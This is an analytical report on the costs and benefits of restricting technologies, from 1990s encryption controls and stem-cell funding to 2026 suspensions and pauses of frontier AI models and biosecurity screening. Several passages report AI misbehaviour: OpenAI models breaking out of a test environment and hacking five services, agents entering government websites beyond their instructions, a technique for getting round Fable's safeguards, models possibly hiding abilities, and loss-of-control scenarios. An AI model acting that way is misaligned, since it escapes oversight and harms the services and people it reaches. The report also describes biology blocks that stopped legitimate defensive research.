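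A study sponsored by thirteen large American technology companies predicted that the encryption controls would cost American companies up to 30% of an expected $200 billion in computer system sales in 2000, according to a news brief, *Encryption sales ban costs U.S. $60 billion* (1996). The forecast assumes that many customers would buy a whole computer system elsewhere for the sake of its encryption. The government relaxed the rules before the forecast could be tested. But American computer and software companies grew quickly throughout the late 1990s, when a loss on that scale should have started to show.

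Smaller companies that specialised in security probably had more to lose. Baltimore Technologies in Ireland and Check Point in Israel sold strong encryption to large foreign customers. Some foreign suppliers advertised that American products came with red tape and might be weak. The Congressional Research Service's *Encryption Technology* notes that American companies also had to make separate versions for home and export.

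The Clinton administration announced looser controls in September 1999. The Bureau of Export Administration's *2000 Foreign Policy Report* (2000) says the new policy required a single technical review before sale and simplified reporting afterward. The rules took effect in January 2000, and CCIA (2000), a trade group, welcomed them as "a sea change for the high-tech industry".

One harm emerged only in 2015, when researchers found that attackers could trick browsers and websites into using the weak export encryption settings, which many programs had kept for compatibility. The affected sites included those of the White House and the NSA. Any intelligence gained in the 1990s is still largely secret, so outsiders can't tell whether the controls were worth it.

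### Stem cells

Human embryonic stem cells can develop into any type of cell in the body, but scientists originally obtained them by destroying embryos. In August 2001 President George W. Bush limited federal funding to research on existing cell lines (cells that keep multiplying in the laboratory). Scientists could still create new lines with private or state money.

This case has the best evidence because it comes with a comparison group. *Growing Stem Cells* (Furman, Murray and Stern, 2012) used the growth of comparable research to estimate how much stem-cell work the United States would have produced without the policy. According to a summary by ITIF (2012), an American think tank that supports public research spending, American scientists published 35 to 40% fewer papers than expected.

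The shortfall came mostly between 2001 and 2003. Furman and colleagues found that researchers at elite American institutions, and those who worked with foreign partners, drove the later recovery. They could find other funding or use laboratories abroad, which scientists at less wealthy universities often could not. California voters approved $3 billion for stem-cell research in 2004, and President Obama lifted the federal limit in 2009. Some of the apparent foreign lead was also false, because the South Korean scientist Hwang Woo-suk, who became famous in 2004 and 2005 for claiming to have cloned human embryos to make stem cells, had faked his results.

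The 2001 policy allowed the first federal funding the field had ever received, as Furman and colleagues point out, although ITIF describes it as a ban on federal funding. It was restrictive only compared with the broader funding that the Clinton administration had planned but never paid out. Whether the policy caused a loss, and how large, depends on whether the Clinton plan would otherwise have gone ahead or the field would have remained without federal funding.

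### Biological weapons

President Richard Nixon renounced biological weapons in November 1969 and ordered the army to destroy its stocks, but the United States kept its research on defences. Nixon's advisers doubted that germs would be very useful in battle, because they act slowly and can spread unpredictably. The country also already had nuclear weapons to deter an attack. Germ weapons are fairly cheap, so American work on them might have shown poorer countries how to threaten the United States. In 1972 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain opened a treaty banning the weapons for signature, but it provided for no routine inspections.

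The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention and then secretly built the largest biological weapons programme in history, much of it inside Biopreparat, a supposedly civilian organisation. The programme employed tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people, and the government blamed contaminated meat. Western governments did not learn the programme's scale until a senior scientist, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected to Britain in 1989.

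The cheating gave the Soviet Union the ability to mass-produce anthrax, plague and smallpox weapons, which might have killed enormous numbers of people in a war. But the weapons are not known to have helped the Soviet Union in any war or negotiation, and they did not prevent its collapse in 1991. Because they were secret, they couldn't deter an enemy or win concessions, and using them against the United States would have risked nuclear retaliation.

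Ken Alibek, a former deputy head of the Soviet biological weapons agency Biopreparat, wrote that he and his colleagues had never believed the Americans had ended their own weapons program. If their superiors thought the same, some of the Soviet cheating may have come from fear of falling behind. Inspections might have reassured Soviet leaders, though a government set on having the weapons would probably have hidden them anyway.

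A country can therefore sometimes hold back safely even when its rival cheats on a huge scale. But the United States hardly needed the weapon it gave up and kept a more powerful one, while a country that gave up advanced AI would have no obvious substitute.

### Genetic engineering

In July 1974 the Stanford biochemist Paul Berg and ten colleagues publicly asked scientists to postpone some experiments that joined DNA from different organisms. They worried, for example, that researchers might give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics. As far as anyone knows, scientists complied. In February 1975 about 140 of them met at Asilomar in California and replaced the pause with rules that required safer laboratories for riskier experiments. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) made similar rules a condition of its funding in 1976.

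The biotechnology industry began almost immediately after the pause. Genentech opened in California in April 1976, and American regulators approved its human insulin, made by genetically altered bacteria, in 1982. The United States went on to lead the industry. The insulin might have arrived a few months sooner without the pause, but it is hard to see any lasting damage.

The rules that followed probably set individual scientists back more than the pause did. In 1978 Walter Gilbert's group at Harvard wanted to put the human insulin gene into bacteria, which required a maximum-security laboratory. The group flew to Porton Down, a British military site, but the experiment failed because the samples were contaminated with rat DNA. Genentech built the gene from chemicals. The strictest rules covered DNA taken from human cells but not synthetic copies, so the company could work in California,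 and it produced human insulin in bacteria first.

### Eighteen days without Fable

On 12 June 2026, Anthropic received a US government order barring all foreign nationals from its newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the order also covered foreigners inside the United States, including its own foreign employees. SiliconANGLE's *White House forces Anthropic to disable new frontier models* (2026) reports that the order made no exception for citizens of allied countries. Anthropic couldn't reliably separate users by nationality, so it switched the models off for everyone.

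Anthropic understood that officials had learned of a way around Fable's safeguards. It had seen the technique used to find a few minor software flaws, which it said other public models could also find. The Commerce Department lifted the order on 30 June after a review (Miller, 2026, *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*), and Anthropic began restoring access the next day.

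*Anthropic's best AI model struggles to attract users as cheaper tools thrive* (Hammond, 2026) reports that Anthropic's revenue was running at $47 billion a year in May and $65 billion in July. The midpoint gives about $4.7 billion for June. Ramp's *Cracks in the AI Thesis*, which uses spending data from American businesses, finds that Fable made up 11.4% of their spending on Anthropic's models in the month after its return. Assuming it would have had the same share in June, a rough estimate of the direct loss from the 18 lost days is $320 million, or just under 3% of that quarter's revenue. This estimate leaves out Mythos, and Fable might have sold better in its first weeks. But the true figure could be much lower, because many customers probably switched to Anthropic's other models, which remained available.

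Hammond reports that Anthropic's growth suffered in June, largely because of the order, and then rebounded. It is harder to blame the order for a lasting slowdown, because sales barely grew in August and September, when both models were available. *Anthropic's growth just flattened (really)* (Blodget, 2026) gives revenue of $16.8 billion for July to September, compared with the roughly $16.3 billion Anthropic would have earned if sales had stayed at July's level. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) points to other causes, including stronger competition from OpenAI, disappointing Anthropic models and Fable's rules on keeping customer data.

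American customers did not leave in large numbers. Ramp found that 43.5% of US businesses paid for Anthropic's products in July, up 1.1 percentage points from June, while OpenAI's share rose 0.2 points to 39.7%. TechRadar's *Anthropic becomes the 'Apple of AI' as it grabs most revenue* reports that in every month from December 2025 to July, Anthropic received more than 60% of spending through Vercel, a service developers use to reach many companies' models.

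Ramp's data leave out foreign businesses, which had the most reason to look for another supplier. Anthropic warned investors in its prospectus that similar orders could do "significant reputational harm", according to Business Standard's *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026). The prospectus gave no figure for the cost of the June order. A prospectus is supposed to list everything that might go wrong, so the warning is weak evidence that customers were already leaving.

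### OpenAI's pauses

OpenAI's pauses were voluntary and affected models still in development. In July 2026 its models broke out of a test environment and hacked five services, including Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). OpenAI then stopped reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from the results of its own attempts, for two weeks on the latest models it planned to release. Its largest planned run stayed on hold longer, while smaller runs continued.

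OpenAI's second pause, from 20 September to 1 October, covered training and evaluation of its most capable models. It followed cases in which AI agents had gone beyond their instructions and entered government websites without permission. *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) reports that the company also held back a finished model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because it "didn't quite meet the bar".

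OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) says that the new security work caused "great cost and delays to frontier research", but gives no total. Sales figures can't yet be used to estimate it. Hammond reports that OpenAI's annualised revenue had risen 35% in the quarter by late August, after the first pause, but customers were paying for models OpenAI had already finished. A training pause should affect revenue months later, when the next model arrives late or is worse than planned.

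OpenAI may lose more research computing to the new safeguards than it did to the pauses. It estimates that monitoring adds about 20% to the computing needed to run the models it monitors. If those models use half of its research computing budget, the same work would require 10% more computing overall. With a fixed budget, OpenAI would lose about 33 days of research computing a year, compared with 25 days for the two pauses together. It may recover some of that time if monitoring catches faults that would otherwise ruin a training run or cause another break-in.

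### Why some restrictions cost more

A restriction does the most harm when customers can easily buy from someone else and the restriction lasts long enough for them to do so. A satellite operator that chose Astrium in 2003 would typically not need a replacement for about 15 years, so Lockheed Martin lost that sale permanently. Companies that build AI into their products can switch sooner, but DoorDash might need six months to replace one Chinese model, far longer than the 18 days that the June order lasted. If the order had lasted a year, many of Anthropic's foreign customers would probably have switched to other suppliers.

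Broad restrictions can also affect people they weren't aimed at. Congress was worried about China, but its satellite law also put off buyers in Canada and the Arab world. The June order was aimed at foreigners but ended up cutting off Americans. Exempting allies would have saved many of the satellite sales, though some technology might then have leaked through those allies. An agreement with other suppliers can keep customers from buying elsewhere. In December 1998 the United States and 32 other countries agreed on common limits for encryption, but governments applied them unevenly and Washington loosened its own rules a year later.

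Exemptions help only the people who can use them. Genentech could work with synthetic DNA, and elite stem-cell laboratories could find private donors. Likewise, an exemption for narrow scientific tools would do little for a laboratory that relies on general-purpose models.

### How much can seven cases show?

Of the studies discussed here, only the one by Furman and colleagues estimates what would have happened without the restriction. The available satellite figures mostly compare the years before and after the controls, when the American share fell from 75% to 45%. If the weak euro and other changes would have reduced the share to 60% anyway, the controls caused only half of the fall. If the share would otherwise have risen, the controls lowered it by more than 30 percentage points.

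The best-known cases are a selective sample. Industry groups often cite satellites because the losses were large, and scientists remember Asilomar partly because genetic engineering turned out to be safer than they had feared. Successful precautions are also hard to recognise, because nobody can observe an accident that was prevented.

These cases show that restrictions sometimes weaken a country and sometimes don't, but we can't use them to estimate the size of the effect for AI. None of the older technologies could help improve itself, so the effect of losing a few months in the 1970s may be a poor guide to the effect of losing a few months now. Small effects are also hard to detect in a fast-growing business. Anthropic's revenue was rising by about 18% a month between May and July, so it would have made up a 3% loss in under a week.

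## Could the same tools make a country less secure?

The last step of the security argument is the claim that a restriction weakens a country more than it protects it. Testing this claim requires estimating how much danger the restricted AI creates and how much of that danger the restriction would remove. In biology, the danger comes mainly from people who might misuse the tools, but with the most capable general-purpose models, it may also come from the AI itself.

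### Three kinds of biological tool

Much of biology is dual use, meaning that the same knowledge can serve peaceful and harmful purposes. A team that understands how a virus enters human cells can design a vaccine against it, and someone else might use the same knowledge to do harm.

AlphaFold probably adds little to this danger, because users can't learn from it whether a protein is dangerous or how to make it. Laboratories had already worked out the structures of many proteins from the best-studied pathogens before AlphaFold existed.

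Protein design tools go further because they propose sequences that nature has never produced. They might extend what experts can do, since they are most useful to people who already know what to ask for and how to test the result. General-purpose models can explain, plan and find mistakes, so they could supply some of that expertise to people who lack it, which might increase the number of people who can do this work. *Deterrence by Resilience*, a Harvard report by Sherwood-Randall, McQuade and colleagues (2026), also treats the two kinds of tool separately.

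### A trial with 153 novices

The best public evidence on inexperienced people comes from *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026). Hong, Kleinman and colleagues randomly assigned 153 people with almost no laboratory experience to two groups at a laboratory in Massachusetts. One group had the internet, and the other also had the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with their safety filters switched off. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, participants worked alone on five standard tasks, such as measuring tiny volumes of liquid and keeping human cells alive.

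Four of the 77 people with AI completed the three core tasks (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without it (6.6%), a difference that could easily be due to chance. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model.

The AI group did somewhat better on less demanding measures. In the cell task, 69% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55% of the other group, and they succeeded about six days sooner. The AI group was ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps tracked. Hong and colleagues pooled all five tasks and estimate that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62.

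The trial is decent evidence against a huge effect in mid-2025 but weak evidence against a moderate one. The team had expected 19% of the internet group and 40% of the AI group to finish the core tasks. Because so few participants succeeded, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

There are reasons to expect a larger effect now. Today's models are much stronger than those used in the trial, where even GPT-5 arrived only in the last weeks. The older models often made mistakes when analysing DNA sequences, and newer biological tools make fewer. People are also getting better at using AI, and automated laboratories could do some of the work that the novices failed to do. But the trial was easier than a real project would be, because it supplied a working laboratory and simplified some of the tasks.

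The trial also provides little evidence about experts. A trained biologist can discard a model's bad suggestions and use the good ones, but a novice may not notice the errors.

### How Anthropic rates its models

Anthropic rates its models against two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. CB-1 covers help with known types of weapon, and CB-2 covers help with new types. In June 2026 Anthropic judged that its smaller Sonnet 5 would give only limited help to people who couldn't otherwise make such weapons. A month later it treated the larger Opus 5 as having reached CB-1 but not CB-2. Anthropic's September *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5.1 reaches the same conclusion about that model, though "with some uncertainty" about CB-2.

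As part of the most recent assessment, in November, teams of experts used Mythos 5.2 to write research proposals. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the results. Graders estimated that the work would have taken 15 working days without the model; their estimate for work done with Opus 5.5 was 8.4 days. The teams had 16 hours, or two working days, so Mythos 5.2 made them perhaps seven times faster. But no proposal scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and the model repeatedly overestimated how new its ideas were. Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5.2 was still below CB-2.

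Mowshowitz agrees with that decision but complains that Anthropic hasn't made clear what score would have changed it, and doubts that such tests would catch a sudden jump in ability beforehand. Anthropic also reworded its CB-2 threshold this year. According to ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, the threshold used to describe a model that could assist moderately resourced teams with expert backing, and now describes one that could replace world-leading specialists throughout the development of a new weapon. That sounds like a higher bar, although Anthropic calls the change a clarification. MCNAIR, which reviewed the public evidence on Mythos 5.1, wants outside organisations to run tests and assess the risk independently. This seems reasonable, since a company that sells a model has an interest in finding it safe.

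In September Anthropic disclosed that it had blocked scientists who used Claude "in ways that could support biological weapons development", according to CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons*. Leong (2026), in *Anthropic Threat Report Exposes Attempts To Build Biological Weapons With Claude*, adds that state-backed research groups were among the users. Their work may have had an innocent purpose, as is usually possible with dual-use research. But if trained scientists are the main concern, a trial with novices doesn't measure the main risk.

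Safeguards also block legitimate science. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*, reports that Anthropic cut Fable 5's biology blocks by about 85% in August to reduce false alarms. The model still blocks dual-use subjects such as virology and toxicology, so researchers working on defences are often the most affected. Tiered access can let some of them use the model for this work.

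### Checking DNA orders

Before a design on a computer can infect anyone, a laboratory needs physical DNA to build it, which it usually orders from a specialist company or makes on a benchtop machine. Governments can therefore reduce the danger without restricting AI by requiring suppliers to check each customer's identity and order.

The US government first asked suppliers to screen nucleic acid orders voluntarily in 2010. According to *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (2026), the Biden administration made screening a condition of federal funding in 2023, but the Trump administration set that policy aside in 2025, leaving its future unclear. In June 2026, scientists and former White House officials used GEN's *Open Letter* (2026) to call for mandatory screening.

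The White House issued a new DNA screening policy on 5 November. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* explains that anyone who receives federal money for life sciences research will have to buy synthetic DNA, and the benchtop machines that make it, from certified suppliers. The suppliers must use screening software that NIST, a federal standards agency, has tested, and the software must report flagged orders to the authorities. A laboratory that breaks the rules can lose its funding and be barred from federal grants for up to five years. The policy takes full effect in October 2027.

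The US policy on screening synthetic DNA orders doesn't cover privately funded buyers, though two bills in Congress would extend screening to the whole market. Large American suppliers support the bills because they now compete with firms that skip the checks. NIST's work also depends on funding it may not get. *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), a Chinese report on the policy, quotes Drew Endy of Stanford calling the shift from voluntary to verified screening real progress. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins calls screening one tool among many and wants more money for vaccines and hospitals.

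*Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* (Monrad, Janika and Tessa, 2026) sets out the 2030 targets of Sentinel Bio, a biosecurity funder. The funder wants more than 80% of suppliers to screen orders and customers, and 90% to recognise dangerous sequences in realistic tests. If the second target applies only to suppliers that screen, about 72% of all suppliers would do both.

Screening matters for the security argument because it does little to weaken the country that requires it. It doesn't slow any AI model, and it may not put American companies at a disadvantage. Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, expects foreign suppliers to adopt American rules to sell in the United States, and describes similar efforts in Britain, the European Union and New Zealand. A restriction on biological AI should therefore be credited only with reducing the danger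 that would remain after screening.

### Using the same tools for defence

Restricting biological AI could also make a country less safe by slowing the people who detect outbreaks, identify their causes, and produce vaccines and treatments. Structure prediction can help with the last two, for example by suggesting which part of a viral protein an antibody could reach. *Biosecurity for the Age of AI* (Issues in Science and Technology, 2026) argues that such uses deserve at least as much attention as the threat.

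If infections double every week during an epidemic, a treatment that is ready three weeks sooner arrives when the outbreak is one eighth of the size. But designing a treatment faster doesn't always get it to patients sooner. Moderna and the US National Institutes of Health settled on the design of their Covid-19 vaccine within days of seeing the virus's genome in January 2020, but the public couldn't get it until December. Trials and manufacturing took nearly all of that time, as they did for the redesigned antibody that the Pentagon paid for.

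Detecting biological threats may need the most work. The Federation of American Scientists' *Transforming American Biosecurity* (2026) calls the American system "structurally incapable" of detecting and responding to certain classes of threat. Better AI won't fix that if hospitals and laboratories don't collect the samples.

The defensive benefits of structure prediction alone seem likely to exceed the added danger, though nobody has measured either. The balance is harder to judge for design tools and general-purpose models, which could increase both the benefits and the danger much more.

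### Accidents, loss of control and races

Many proposed restrictions are meant to prevent dangers that can arise without a malicious user. One is an accident, such as OpenAI's models breaking out of their test environment in July 2026. Another is loss of control, in which an AI pursues goals its developers didn't intend and people can no longer stop it. AlphaFold poses no such danger because it has no goals and takes no actions.

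Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk from misaligned models from "very low" to "low" in September, after a series of incidents. Its *Risk Report* (2026), from a month earlier, lists reasons its assessments might be too optimistic. Models may have stronger hidden abilities than the company believes, and their abilities might change suddenly as they grow.

A race makes both dangers worse if each side skips safety work to get ahead. Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman modelled this in *Racing to the Precipice* (2016). Each team has a level of capability and chooses a level of caution from 0 to 1. Caution slows a team down, so the team with the highest capability minus caution wins. The winner's level of caution is the probability that its AI causes no disaster.

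Suppose one team has a capability of 0.9, and its rival has 0.7 and takes no precautions. The leader can set its caution at just under 0.2 and still win, which leaves about an 80% chance of disaster. If the rival's capability were only 0.3, the leader could raise its caution to almost 0.6, and the chance would fall to about 40%. These percentages are far too high for a real forecast, because the model assumes that a team without precautions always causes a disaster. The example still shows why both sides of the debate can appeal to safety. A restriction that shrinks a careful country's lead could backfire, but an agreement that made the rival more careful would help, since the leader would then lose less by taking precautions of its own.

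### When does a restriction pay?

These considerations fit into a simple comparison. A restriction pays if

fall in the probability of a catastrophe × cost of the catastrophe > strength given up

with the cost and the strength in the same unit. Here are two sets of assumed numbers, in money:

| Invented example | Effective restriction | Ineffective restriction |
|---|---|---|
| Fall in the probability of a catastrophe | 1 percentage point | 0.1 percentage points |
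| Cost of the catastrophe | $50 trillion | $50 trillion |
| Expected loss avoided | $500 billion | $50 billion |
| Strength given up | $200 billion | $200 billion |
| Does it pay? | Yes | No |

The only difference is how much the restriction reduces the probability of catastrophe. The restriction breaks even if it reduces that probability by 0.4 percentage points, and nobody can measure the risk of an unprecedented event that precisely, so two people could agree on everything in this report about AlphaFold, drugs and armies and still disagree about the restriction.

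The fall in the risk of catastrophe has to be a net figure. Suppose a rule makes American laboratories one percentage point less likely to cause a catastrophe, but a less careful rival moves ahead and adds 0.7 points to the risk. The net fall is then 0.3 points, which is too small to justify the restriction. Any reduction that DNA screening would have achieved anyway also has to be subtracted.

Money is also an awkward unit for the worst cases. A pandemic might cost $50 trillion, but human extinction has no obvious price.

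### How much risk is growth worth?

The Stanford economist Charles Jones weighs prosperity against the risk of extinction in *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023). He considers how long to keep using a hypothetical AI that makes everyone's consumption grow by 10% a year but carries a 1% chance each year of killing everyone.

Jones starts from what people will pay to reduce their risk of dying, which implies that Americans value a year of life at about $250,000. That is roughly six times the $40,000 an average person consumes in a year. A 1% chance of losing everything is then as bad as losing 6% of consumption, and 10% growth is worth more than that, so society should use the AI. As people get richer, they value their lives more relative to extra consumption. Society should stop when a year of life is worth ten years' consumption, because the 1% risk then cancels the 10% growth.

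How soon that happens depends on how quickly extra consumption loses its value, which economists describe with a number called risk aversion. When it is 1, every doubling of consumption improves a person's life by the same amount. When it is 2, each doubling adds half as much as the one before, so even infinite wealth could improve life only up to a limit.

| Risk aversion | Years to use the AI | Consumption at the end | Total risk of extinction |
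|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 55 times today's | 33% |
| 2 | 4.5 | 1.57 times today's | 4% |
| 3 | 2.4 | 1.27 times today's | 2% |

If the annual risk is 2% instead of 1%, society should never switch the AI on, whichever row is right. Jones says these risk figures are "completely made up", so the model can't settle whether to build advanced AI. But it shows that anyone who accepts a one-in-three chance of extinction for growth must believe that wealth stays valuable to people who are already very rich.

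Medical gains raise the acceptable risk more than economic gains do. In a second version of the model, the risk comes all at once when society adopts the AI. With a risk aversion of 2, people should accept a risk of up to 4.9% for 10% growth, and only about 7% even for infinite consumption. If the AI also halves the death rate, so that people live to 200 on average, the acceptable risk for 10% growth rises to 29%, because added years of life don't lose value the way extra consumption does. Longer life is the model's strongest reason for taking risks with AI, and it is the kind of gain that AlphaFold's supporters hope for. But so far no AI-designed drug has full American approval.

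One objection is that society could delay using a dangerous AI, rather than use it now or never. Jones acknowledges that safety research might reduce the risk and that waiting until it does may be best. An online extension of the model, *‘The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk’*, adds the option of a pause. Its results, corrected for a coding error in August 2025, show that pausing is best under some assumptions.

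Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, calculates what such a delay would have to achieve. In Gan's scenario, developing AI at full speed takes 18 months and has a 75% chance of ending in an irreversible loss of human control, a figure based on a forecasting group's judgment. A proposed safety limit would require the final model to be about 57 times less dangerous, which means halving the danger nearly six times. Gan assumes each halving takes about three months even if all computing goes into safety research, so the total is just over 17 months. If the country can delay for a year before a rival catches up, it has 30 months. Safety research then has to be at least 57% as productive as Gan assumes, and somewhat more once the laboratory also has to develop the model. If the country could delay for only eight months, the minimum would be about 66%.

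Under one policy that meets both limits, an 8% chance of catastrophe remains and customers lose 13% of the value of AI services over five years. That would be a very good trade-off. But nobody knows how productive safety research is, and if its productivity is far enough below what was assumed, no policy can meet both limits.

The security argument is mostly about a rival that makes its own decisions, which neither model includes. To add one using Jones's numbers, suppose two countries each have an AI that brings 10% growth to its own people but adds 1% a year to everyone's risk of extinction. If one country stops, it gives up 10% growth to avoid a loss worth 6%, so it does better to carry on, whatever the other does. But if both stop, each avoids a loss worth 12%, which is more than the growth it gives up, so the two countries are in a prisoner's dilemma.
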